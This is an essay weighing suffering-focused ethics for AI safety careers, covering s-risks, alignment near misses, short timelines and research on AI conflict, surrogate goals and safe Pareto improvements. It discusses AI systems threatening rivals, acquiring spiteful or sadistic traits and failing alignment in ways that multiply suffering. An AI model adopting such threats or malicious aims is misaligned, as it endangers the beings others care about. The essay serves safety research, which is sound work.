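# Suffering-focused ethics and the choice of s-risk work in AI safety careers

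## The moral views and how they lead to a priority on s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, over creating happiness. Some of these views give happiness no weight, while others give it less weight than suffering. They bear on careers in AI safety because the field includes different kinds of work. Most of it is on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. People often do this work because they fear that a misaligned system could kill everyone. A much smaller group of researchers studies s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, large even compared with the suffering otherwise expected in the future. Researchers in both groups often accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most.

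Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, and a measure can reduce it without reducing s-risk, or the reverse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the notes of a talk by Max Daniel, gives a toy example. If engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut down after a thousand years, this would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI could kill everyone in the meantime, but it would rule out suffering that lasts for millions of years. Disaster shelters, by contrast, may help humanity survive without changing how the future goes if it does.

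Daniel's talk defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since changed the definition to require that the suffering be significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can still influence. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could meet the old definition through size alone, even if its members rarely suffered. The new definition partly assumes the conclusion that s-risks deserve priority, because a longtermist who wants to reduce suffering will almost by definition care about them, provided they are likely enough and can be reduced.

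Daniel warned in his talk that the severity of s-risks does not by itself make working on them the best choice, because probability, tractability and neglect also matter. He considered s-risks not much less likely than extinction from AI. They could arise without anyone wanting suffering for its own sake. An AI indifferent to suffering might create sentient programs as tools, people might build digital minds that suffer and cannot say so, and agents competing for resources might harm each other's populations.

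### Which views count as downside-focused

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018, last updated 2021), Lukas Gloor works out what people with these values should prioritize. Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, its holders should mainly work on making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if they should mainly try to secure very good futures.

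Several different moral theories are downside-focused. Tranquilism holds that what is bad about an experience is the craving for it to change, so untroubled contentment leaves nothing to improve. Antifrustrationism takes a similar view of preferences, holding that a frustrated preference is bad but that creating a new preference and satisfying it adds no value. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes such theories as treating happiness as the absence of something bothersome, which is why people who hold them can regret a miserable life but see no loss when a happy life never begins.

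Negative-leaning utilitarians value happiness but give it less weight than suffering. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They may value additional happy lives, but they give so much weight to lives with negative welfare that Gloor expects all but the mildest versions of prioritarianism to be downside-focused. Asymmetric person-affecting views hold that adding a happy person to the world is neutral and adding a miserable one is bad. Gloor also lists some views outside the welfare tradition that prioritize preventing suffering or rights violations.

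Whether a moral view is upside-focused or downside-focused depends on facts as well as values. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, and Gloor classes them as upside-focused only because there seems to be more future happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If there were good reason to expect a terrible future, and little hope of improving it, they would become downside-focused without changing their values. Conversely, a person-affecting view could become upside-focused if people alive today had a realistic chance of enormously long and happy lives.

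### Why the worst futures dominate the calculation

Gloor illustrates the priority on s-risks with two groups of possible futures. In 10% of futures, things carry on indefinitely as they are now, with all suffering confined to Earth. In another 10%, a civilisation from Earth colonises space and produces astronomical suffering and little or no happiness. An altruist can either turn every future of the first kind into a paradise free of suffering, or make the second kind slightly less likely.

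Gloor gives no figure for how much worse an astronomically bad future is than business as usual, so this example assumes that business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering and an astronomically bad future contains 1,000,000. Replacing business as usual with paradise in 10% of futures reduces expected suffering by 0.1 units. Lowering the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9%, with business as usual becoming one percentage point more likely, reduces it by 0.01 × 999,999, or almost 10,000 units, which is about a hundred thousand times as much. With these probabilities, the one-point cut reduces expected suffering more whenever the astronomically bad future contains more than eleven times as much suffering as business as usual.

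The sum leaves out happiness, and it compares two interventions of very unequal difficulty without accounting for the resources each requires. It does show why someone who mainly wants less suffering should not aim at utopia. Once the comparison includes a vast paradise, the largest gap in value for an upside-focused person lies between that paradise and everything else, while for a downside-focused person it still lies between astronomical suffering and everything else. If 99% of an astronomically large population lives well and 1% suffers greatly, Gloor counts the suffering as an s-risk, though many upside-focused people would consider that future well worth having.

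Gloor estimates that this reasoning leads someone to prioritise s-risks if they think preventing extreme suffering counts roughly 100 times as much as creating optimised happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times. In the comments, Gloor gives 100 as a personal estimate and describes the higher number as a conservative allowance. The ratio compares the best and worst states that advanced technology could produce. Presumably nobody has experienced either, so it is hard to have a firm view of the right ratio. Suffering seems stronger than happiness to many people, but that could be an accident of biology. There was more evolutionary pressure to stop animals from maximising their own pleasure than from maximising their own pain.

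The cut-off, meaning how much more weight someone must give suffering than happiness before s-risk work becomes the priority, depends on how optimistic they are. Imagine two futures with equally large populations, one at the height of happiness and the other in extreme suffering. Suppose that a given amount of work could make the happy future more likely by one in a thousand, or the terrible one less likely by one in a hundred thousand. The first change is 100 times larger, so the cut-off is 100. An optimist might think terrible futures so unlikely that the same work would reduce their probability by only one in a million, which raises the cut-off to 1,000. For a pessimist who expects a reduction of one in ten thousand, it is 10. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a suffering-focused view does not always make s-risks the priority. Someone who counts suffering 20 times as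 heavily as happiness is suffering-focused by any ordinary standard, but at a cut-off of 100 they should still work mainly on securing a good future.

Gloor is fairly pessimistic. In the post, Gloor estimates that a near-ideal future, with some suffering but close to the maximum of happiness, is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space colonisation leads to far less happiness. Most futures in that range mix happiness with suffering, and Gloor thinks the very worst ones are also very rare, so the estimate does not mean that extremely bad futures are 40 times likelier than near-ideal ones. In reply to a reader, Gloor judged extremely good outcomes a lot likelier than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones deliberately.

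The 40-to-1 figure implies that about one colonising future in forty is near-ideal. Gloor listed developments that could raise the estimate to something like one in ten:

- a country redistributing wealth so as to end poverty, without really bad side effects
- leading countries reaching a vastly consequential agreement on climate change or AI
- population forecasts falling to sustainable levels
- many countries banning factory farming within a couple of decades, especially for reasons other than economics
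- a major research jurisdiction banning or tightly regulating some AI algorithms for fear of needlessly creating sentient minds
- alignment breakthroughs that make most AI safety researchers much more optimistic

Most items on the list concern how well societies coordinate and whom they care about. Gloor doubts that self-interest will lead people to arrange the future sensibly.

### Objections to the moral premise

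All of this assumes that suffering deserves extra weight. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), argues that it does not. Negative utilitarianism is the best-known suffering-focused theory, and Ord distinguishes four versions of it, from strongest to weakest. In the absolute version, only suffering counts. In the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. In the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but not suffering beyond a certain amount. The weak version gives suffering more weight than happiness.

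There are simple counterexamples to the first two views. An absolute negative utilitarian would not mind if a flourishing utopia lost almost all its joy, so long as nobody suffered. A lexical negative utilitarian would destroy that joy to spare one inhabitant the prick of a rose thorn. Ord argues against the threshold version in small steps. Extreme agony is only finitely worse than a slightly milder pain, which is only finitely worse than the next, and so on down to a pinprick. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness can outweigh the agony of a million people. Anyone who denies this must accept a sudden jump in badness between two neighboring pains.

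Simon Knutsson (2016), a philosopher who defends suffering-focused views, replies that a threshold need not be sharp, just as no single hair separates the bald from the rest. Alternatively, the value of happiness could have a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most a million units, it can never make up for suffering that counts for two million, though it can still outweigh suffering that counts for half a million. Ord had allowed for something like this ceiling and found it very unintuitive. Their remaining disagreement is about plausibility, and neither has shown the other's position to be incoherent.

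The weak version matters most for careers because Gloor's cut-off is stated as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Ord doubts that the rate means anything without a common scale for the two. He argues that the only workable scale is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing, but that on this scale the weak version can reject trades that are better for everyone involved. For example, everyone might gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much morally, the suffering weighs 50 against 10 for the happiness, so the trade is wrong.

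Knutsson objects to Ord's everyday examples of such trades, such as going to the gym or running for a bus. Exercise prevents later suffering, so even a strict negative utilitarian can recommend it. A clearer example is someone who agrees to be made ill in a medical trial and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. Knutsson is willing to call that unwise. The more general reply is that suffering may be worse for the person as well as worse morally. If so, the trade was never in everyone's interest. This removes the conflict, but at a weight of 100 it implies that people who accept suffering for much less happiness in return are badly mistaken about their own good.

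The most famous objection is that someone who only wants to minimise suffering should destroy the world if they could. Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Ord endorses it. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would be right on that theory to kill everyone and replace them with new beings if this even slightly increased total happiness minus suffering. Knutsson finds the usual defences, such as the claim that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best option in practice, no more convincing for traditional utilitarianism than for the negative kind. Negative utilitarians can also give practical reasons against trying to kill everyone, for instance that an attempt using AI could fill space with new sentient beings. Knutsson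 even finds the traditional theory's implications more objectionable, because killing to prevent something worse seems easier to excuse than killing to bring happier beings into existence.

If Knutsson is right, the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. But his argument won't reassure someone who rejects any theory that could require killing everyone. That person can still give priority to suffering within a morality that forbids mass killing. Gloor takes roughly this position, combining concern for suffering with a duty to cooperate with people who hold other values and not to raise the risk of extinction.

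A reader could accept every argument in Ord's essay and still have reason to put s-risks first. Ord invites readers drawn to negative utilitarianism to consider prioritarianism, or theories that deny any value in adding happy lives. He rejects these too, but thinks them much more plausible. Gloor lists prioritarianism as a downside-focused view, along with asymmetric versions of the idea that new happy lives add no value.

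One commenter on Gloor's post argued that "downside-focused" lumps together people who want different things. An absolute negative utilitarian might welcome the end of the world, while a very weak one agrees with classical utilitarians about almost everything. Gloor answered that views which differ in theory still fall into two large clusters in their practical implications for the long-term future. He argued that people who can expect vast positive value by their own values should protect humanity's survival and potential, and the rest should look for cooperative ways to reduce s-risks. This division works reasonably well for sorting priorities but less well for extinction, since a view can be downside-focused and still give great weight to the survival of people now alive. Gloor later called the distinction crude and accepted that some plausible views may not fit on the spectrum.

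### Evidence from public opinion

Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering argues in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* (2022) that ordinary people already hold views that favour preventing the worst futures. His main evidence is *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one experiment, Americans compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but the preference weakened as the numbers grew, and on average they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. When the populations were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly at larger sizes.

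Vinding adds further surveys. In one, with 14,866 respondents, about a third ranked minimising suffering as the top aim for a future civilisation. In another, about 45% of 99 people said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering in exchange for any number of extra happy years. That small result also bears on Ord's argument about trades, since these people were judging their own lives and many refused. In a pilot study of 172 people, respondents on average wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would create a new world. This ratio is similar to Gloor's cut-off, but it compares numbers of people, while Gloor compares the intensity of experiences.

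The evidence is not strong enough to support the argument. The experiment on population size went no higher than 10 billion people, and worries about overpopulation may have affected the answers even though the instructions ruled out overpopulation, as Vinding acknowledges. Participants in the Caviola experiments also saw creating happy people as good, which strict believers in the asymmetry deny. They even approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. This judgment follows from averagism, which ranks populations by their average welfare and which moral philosophers tend to reject because of implications like this one. In a comment on *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the study's authors warned against basing policy on such reactions, which are often uninformed and shift with the wording of the question.

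Vinding argues that democratic institutions, if they represented their citizens, would care more about preventing vast miserable populations than about creating vast happy ones. He does not argue that a priority is right because it is popular. The surveys give some support to his claim about institutions, but none asked people to choose between reducing a small chance of astronomical suffering and reducing a larger chance of extinction, which is closer to the choice between s-risk work and alignment.

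## The case for staying in alignment work

People who work to prevent extinction usually expect humanity's future to be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the reasons in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They ask whether space colonisation by humanity or its descendants would be good, because nearly everyone who might ever live would live after it. Extrapolating from today's world gives no clear answer. In their model, the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

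Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future agents will want. These agents might share the values people today would hold after long reflection, care about things people today are indifferent to, or value exactly what people today would find terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is very unlikely, because there are many possible goals and few are the reverse of ours. They therefore expect future agents to devote far more resources to creating good things than to creating bad ones. Suffering would mostly be a side effect of other aims, and deliberately created happiness could plausibly outweigh it. They conclude that colonisation is bad in expectation only on views that give suffering relatively strong priority.

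Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of the argument, defends such views and thinks a civilisation spread across space would plausibly contain an enormous number of miserable lives, even if far more were happy. DiGiovanni also thinks the argument is too optimistic for many people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. If a good future needs many things to go right together, while intense pain is bad on its own, then most futures that fall short of the ideal will contain a lot that is bad and little that is good.

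Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a separate argument for pessimists. If humanity dies out, extraterrestrials or another species from Earth might colonise the same region of space, probably with values further from ours. DiGiovanni points out that if the probability of this is p, human survival reduces suffering only if the other colonisers would cause more than 1/p times as much suffering as humans would. At a probability of 25%, that is more than four times as much. They would also start millions of years later and so reach less of the universe. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports so large a difference.

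### Whether survivors could correct the mistake

Someone who is unsure whether the future will be good may still want humanity to survive so that later generations can learn more and correct earlier moral mistakes. If those generations conclude that suffering-focused ethics is right, they can decide not to colonise space, or to do it very carefully. Extinction permanently removes that choice. Some people have argued that this option value makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone with only 1–20% credence in upside-focused views.

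Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value exists but think it is fairly small. To hold back for moral reasons, future agents would need good values, a good understanding of what colonisation would be like, and enough coordination to stop any one group from going ahead. Such agents would probably colonise space fairly humanely anyway. Most of the expected suffering comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would not hold back. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, option value is 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the future's value runs from −0.9 to 0.9.

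Gloor makes the same objection in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. If altruists prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy to their descendants, people will act on suffering-focused conclusions only in the futures where this is least needed. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, after which compassionate people no longer have control. The 2023 post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several versions of this reply. In one, DiGiovanni adds that settlements separated by astronomical distances might be unable to coordinate even if they came to regret expanding. A commenter doubts that reflection would help agents who start from bad values, and gives the example of machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and first reflect on whether to make them green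 or blue.

Gloor still gives option value some weight. Later discoveries could show, for example, that humanity can relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, which would give even a downside-focused person a reason to want humanity to survive. The argument becomes important for someone with substantial credence in upside-focused views, but it gives someone nearly certain of a suffering-focused view little reason to prioritize preventing extinction.

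### Why AI differs from pandemics and nuclear war

Gloor treats AI separately from other extinction risks because some people would probably survive a pandemic or a nuclear war, and their descendants could rebuild. After talking to researchers who had studied recovery, Gloor put the chance that a large catastrophe of this kind would only delay space colonisation at about 80–93%. Even a delay of thousands of years would matter little, because galaxies last for billions.

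Preventing such a catastrophe makes colonisation somewhat more likely. Gloor puts the increase at 10–20% if people prevented all of these catastrophes, but that is too high unless one would otherwise be certain to happen. If the chance of one were 10%, preventing it would raise the probability of colonisation by at most two percentage points. Prevention also reduces s-risks by avoiding a recovery in which survivors might have crueller values or more hostile politics. Gloor tentatively judged that the added risk from colonisation outweighs this reduction, which would make the work unpromising for downside-focused people and possibly harmful by their values. Both estimates are guesses, and a small change in either could reverse the result.

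Gloor was slightly more confident that making recovery from a collapse more likely would raise s-risks. Even here, the practical effects are mixed. For example, developing post-disaster alternative foods might mainly let survivors rebuild from a better starting point, which could make the resulting civilisation safer.

Gloor argues that people have a duty to cooperate with those who hold other values, which rules out trying to make extinction more likely. DiGiovanni adds that disruptive or violent attempts to do so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and could cause catastrophes that leave the survivors worse off. Gloor also argues that, because preventing extinction may harm what downside-focused people care about, a community that takes their views seriously should offset some of the expected harm by supporting targeted work on s-risks.

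Unlike catastrophes that set technology back, a misaligned superintelligence would probably colonise space, because more resources help with almost any goal. Losing human control would then mean a universe full of machines with other aims, which may create suffering as they pursue them. Downside-focused people therefore have a reason to care about alignment even if they think human extinction would not in itself increase future suffering.

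### How alignment could reduce suffering, and how it could add to it

Gloor mentions several kinds of suffering minds that an indifferent AI might create as tools, including digital overseers and scientists, and the inhabitants of simulations of evolutionary history run for research. An AI with some concern for suffering would give up a little efficiency to avoid most of this, perhaps by running fewer or coarser simulations and designing its digital workers to be happy most of the time. Digital minds may be impossible, but Gloor argues that even a credence of 5% or less that they are possible would matter a great deal, because there could be so many of them.

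Alignment work also changes how alignment can fail. Partial progress could produce a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that could cause more suffering than unrelated goals would. For example, developers might try to build an AI that creates as many happy minds as possible but specify happiness slightly wrong. The AI might then fill space with minds that are not happy, some of which suffer. An AI with a random goal would have less reason to create minds at all. Developers might also commit too early to a definition of suffering that leaves out, for instance, simple digital minds or characters in virtual worlds.

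An AI can also carry out its creators' wishes perfectly and still produce a terrible future if the creators hate some group, or if they grant every person, sadists included, vast resources to use as they like. If an AI cares about people, its rivals can threaten to harm them to pressure it. Gloor loosely groups these cases with near misses because successful alignment work makes them more likely.

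A simple model shows when the benefits outweigh the danger. Suppose that a piece of alignment work moves a probability *a* from unaligned to aligned futures, and a probability *m* from unaligned futures to near misses. Let *U*, *A* and *M* be the average suffering in unaligned, aligned and near-miss futures. The shift towards aligned futures reduces expected suffering by *a*(*U* − *A*), and the shift towards near misses increases it by *m*(*M* − *U*). The work reduces suffering on balance if

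*a*(*U* − *A*) > *m*(*M* − *U*).

With the invented values *a* = 10%, *m* = 1%, *U* = 1 and *A* = 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.01 × (*M* − 1), so the work does harm only if an average near miss contains more than 10 times as much suffering as an average unaligned future. If the work creates more near misses, raising *m* to 5%, the threshold falls to 2.8 times.

*M* is an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. It could be well above 1 even if, as Gloor thinks, the vast majority of flawed attempts would lead to no more suffering than a typical unaligned future. If 99 out of 100 near misses contain 1 unit of suffering and the other contains 1,000, the average is about 11, just enough to make the work harmful.

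The result also depends on how much better aligned futures are. With *A* at 0.9 instead of 0.1, alignment work does harm once near misses are slightly more than twice as bad as unaligned futures. DiGiovanni very tentatively considers it plausible that unaligned AI would cause slightly *less* suffering than human colonisers would. Humans tend to value the spread of life, and they may spread its suffering too. If that is right, *A* may be larger than *U*, and alignment could increase suffering even when it succeeds. The usual suffering-focused case for alignment work therefore assumes that the people who control an aligned AI will be compassionate enough, which technical success does not guarantee.

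In 2018 Gloor judged that alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they took great care to avoid them. Taking that care mostly means choosing safer methods, such as building corrigible systems, which people can correct or shut down, leaving more time to notice a mistake. Developers could also start with AI systems of limited impact, used to stabilise the world and prevent arms races. Gloor thinks it very important that early designs not attempt a complete account of human values, because a nearly complete one could produce the worst near misses. Gloor was also enthusiastic about AI policy work that makes development more careful and cooperative, and recommended that people suited to it give it very high priority.

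By 2023 Gloor had become less willing to say whether an additional alignment researcher increases or decreases s-risks. If researchers who want to protect the long-term future left the field, AI companies would still try to align their systems, and some of those attempts might end in near misses. The model above has no term for turning a near miss into full alignment, though this may be much of what an extra researcher does. With *M* at 10 and *A* at 0.1, moving one percentage point from near misses to aligned futures reduces expected suffering by 0.099, slightly more than moving ten points from unaligned to aligned futures. It is very hard to know whether a given researcher does more of this or more of the opposite.

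Gloor concluded that the net effect of alignment work on s-risks, whether good or bad, is probably smaller than the effect of the most targeted measures. Being unsure whether the effect is good or bad lowers the expected effect, since possible gains and losses partly cancel, but it doesn't show that the actual effect is small. Gloor's other reason, that alignment work affects s-risks only indirectly, seems stronger, but it still assumes that targeted measures work.

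### Why alignment researchers might be the right people for s-risk work

Alignment work and s-risk work need similar skills, so in 2023 Gloor appealed to alignment researchers to give s-risks some of their attention. The first s-risk researchers came to the subject through their moral views and had no special training in machine learning, but many of the most promising measures now depend on understanding how AI systems will work and how developers will train them. One is to keep an AI's design far from any that would cause outcomes worse than extinction, so that a small error cannot produce such a design. Others are training early systems to reason only about the short term and preventing antisocial motives such as spite.

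Gloor hopes that such measures could have lasting effects because agents tend to preserve their goals, though people dispute whether anyone can predictably reduce s-risks. The measures do not depend on alignment succeeding, so someone who expects developers to lose control of AI can still try to reduce the s-risks from the resulting system.

Gloor describes this as a comparative advantage, and directs the appeal to alignment researchers who like to think about strategy and how the future might unfold. The argument mainly shows that they could be good at s-risk work, but comparative advantage also depends on what they would give up. Suppose a researcher would be twice as productive as the average s-risk researcher, but is ten times as productive as the person who would replace them in alignment. They should probably stay where they are unless s-risk work is much more valuable per unit of effort.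 Gloor acknowledges this tradeoff, and in 2018 estimated that talent, expertise and motivation can make up for a difference of one or even two orders of magnitude in effectiveness between kinds of work. A strong alignment researcher could reasonably keep the same job and watch for chances to reduce s-risks through it.

Moral uncertainty also favours work that both sides value. One response to it is to follow the moral view on which the most is at stake. Gloor thinks this predictably favours upside-focused views because they place enormous value on a large future. DiGiovanni disagrees, since on many suffering-focused views the badness of a miserable population also grows without limit as the population does. Gloor gives more weight to an imagined parliament in which each moral view has influence in proportion to its credibility. The members would support work that several of them value, and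 would avoid projects that badly harm some for small benefits to others. They would favour both AI strategy and alignment work that guards against the worst failures.

People who are certain of their values also have reason to make similar compromises, because both sides gain when each helps the other with little sacrifice. Gloor compares people who want a vast future population to parents who want many children. Such parents have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that none of their children ends up predictably miserable.

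This argument is about what a community should do as a whole. It allows a suffering-focused researcher to stay in alignment while others work directly on s-risks, but it does not determine how many people each kind of work needs. That depends on how many people already do each, and far fewer work on s-risks than on alignment.

### What short timelines change

In 2018 Gloor expected upside-focused and downside-focused researchers to favour many of the same approaches, at least while the field was not under strong pressure from short timelines (the expectation that transformative AI will arrive soon). Both groups would want corrigible systems and more time to think. If there was time, they would also want research into foundational problems that might reveal unexpected failures.

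The pressure is now strong. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. In METR's original results, this length doubled about every four months. The new tests add much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

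METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. In response, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifted strongly towards shorter timelines and more moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

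The exact dates are still in dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. But Gloor's condition concerned *perceived* timelines, and the reaction to METR's reports suggests that many people in the field expect transformative AI soon, even if Naam is right about real-world work.

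Time pressure could divide upside-focused and downside-focused researchers by forcing a choice between methods. Suppose there is time to develop only one of two methods. The ambitious method moves ten percentage points of probability from unaligned to aligned futures and two points to near misses. The cautious one moves six points to aligned futures and none to near misses. With *U* = 1, *A* = 0.1 and *M* = 10, the ambitious method increases expected suffering by 0.09, while the cautious one reduces it by 0.054. An upside-focused researcher would probably choose the ambitious method for the four extra points of aligned futures, and a downside-focused one would choose the cautious method. With more time, they might have developed both, or made the ambitious one safer. METR's results show rapid progress, but they do not show whether researchers' priorities have diverged in this way.

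Short timelines also change how a suffering-focused alignment researcher should use their time. According to Newsroom America, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models have improved at designing them. Answers about which alignment methods risk the worst near misses are similarly hard to check. If AI first takes over engineering that is easy to check, researchers' time may become more valuable on questions like this.

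In 2023 Gloor thought it might be too early to design safeguards against s-risks, because nobody knew enough about what transformative AI would look like. Gloor advised alignment researchers to watch for the right moment. If it comes within a few years, people who already work on advanced models will be better placed to act than people who have left to retrain. This assumes that the pressure to ship the next model leaves them time to think about s-risks.

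## The case for working on AI conflict and malicious traits

Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers assumes there is useful s-risk work for them to do. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, tries to provide it through two research programmes, one on conflict between AI systems and the other on how language models acquire malicious traits. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) explains that the charity worries mainly about suffering that an agent creates on purpose. An AI might threaten to harm beings that a rival cares about, and carry out the threat if the rival refuses to give in. It might also be spiteful, sadistic or eager to punish, and cause suffering without any dispute.

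Brauner and Grosse-Holz, by contrast, expect most future suffering to be a side effect of other aims. Even if they are right about how agents will use their resources, CLR could still be right about where the worst suffering will come from, because an agent that wants suffering can design for it. If deliberate suffering were 1,000 times as intense per unit of resources, it would outweigh the accidental kind even if agents devoted only 1% as many resources to it. Nobody knows the ratio, but CLR's focus makes the most sense if it is high.

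Ordinary alignment work does little about conflict. Two AIs could each do exactly what their developers want and still go to war if the developers are rivals. Malicious traits are closer to the usual concerns of alignment, since an AI that shares its developers' decent goals won't be sadistic. CLR's argument is that if alignment fails, an AI that is indifferent to people is much better than one that wants to hurt them. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of failing and 1% of failures produce a malicious AI, for a total risk of 0.2%. Halving either percentage would reduce the total to 0.1%, so the case for targeted work is that the malicious share is easier to halve, perhaps because so few people have tried.

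### How a safe Pareto improvement works

Advanced AIs might bargain over computing power, legal settlements or the values of a successor they train together (DiGiovanni, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, 2026). They may be able to make commitments that others can verify, for instance by handing a decision to a successor whose instructions anyone can inspect. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that such commitments could make conflict worse. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done.

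Each AI could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed. But a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so an AI might decide that a rigid demand is safer.

CLR's proposed remedy is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In the 60% case, suppose the resource is worth 100, a war would destroy 80 of it, and each side is equally likely to win the remaining 20. Each side therefore expects 10 from the war. If they keep the same demands but agree to honor the result of a simulated war, the winner takes the whole 100 and each side expects 50. They don't need to agree on what split is fair. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent. A detailed simulation could cause suffering if the simulated soldiers were sentient, so the AIs would need a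 cruder one.

Surrogate goals are another kind of SPI that deals with threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces them to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) later developed the more general theory of SPIs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

For example, a rival might threaten to harm the people an AI cares about unless it hands over some territory. Before any such dispute, the AI's designers could also give it the goal of preventing something harmless, such as the rival displaying a certain pattern of lights. The AI would take a threat to display the pattern as seriously as a threat to harm people, and give in just as often. If displaying the pattern is slightly easier for the rival than harming people, the rival has reason to threaten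 to display the pattern instead. If bargaining then fails, the rival carries out its threat by displaying the lights, which harms nobody.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that the rival must believe the AI really has the surrogate goal. An AI could also protect itself by committing never to give in to threats, but this would leave the rival worse off. A surrogate goal would not, so the rival has less reason to resist it.

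### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI makes everyone better off than their original strategies would, but an agent may still fear that agreeing to one will change how others bargain. In the example, an AI that accepts a rival's 60% demand gets 40, which is more than the 10 it expects from a real war but less than the 50 it expects from a simulated one. Once the AIs can count on a simulation, they have less reason to give in and more reason to make high demands. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent can protect itself by taking part only if the other side demands no more than it would if the agent didn't take part.

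This does not help against a rival that refuses the SPI and bargains harder against agents known to accept SPIs. Even two willing agents may want different SPIs. If one AI has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 14 from a real war and its rival expects 6. A simulated war would give them 70 and 30 on average, and an equal split would give them 50 each. Either is better than war for both AIs, but the stronger one prefers the simulation and the weaker one prefers the split, so they still have to bargain over which SPI to use.

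*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents would overcome all three problems. In their model, each agent submits a computer program that can read the other programs before it acts. A renegotiation program works out what would happen if everyone followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful, the program proposes a set of outcomes that are better for everyone. If all the programs' sets share an outcome, the agents take it. Otherwise, they keep to their original strategies.

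In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each assistant's favourite slot is worth 3 to its own client and 1 to the other, a third slot is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. If both assistants insist on their favourite slot, the clients don't meet. If the assistants can renegotiate, they can fall back on the third slot.

The theorem guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1. The fallback gives a rival no more than it would get by conceding everything, so the rival gains nothing by bargaining harder to reach it.

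The proof requires agents to know each other's payoffs and be able to check how a program would have responded to other programs. They must choose their programs independently and use a consistent rule for picking among the outcomes they all accept. They must also believe that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. *Update for readers*, a less technical account of the result, calls the assumptions about beliefs "arguably strong". It also reports Lukas Finnveden's objection that the paper's main construction offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives a rival an incentive to exploit it. A conditional offer might fix this, but as of the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni had yet to confirm formally that it works.

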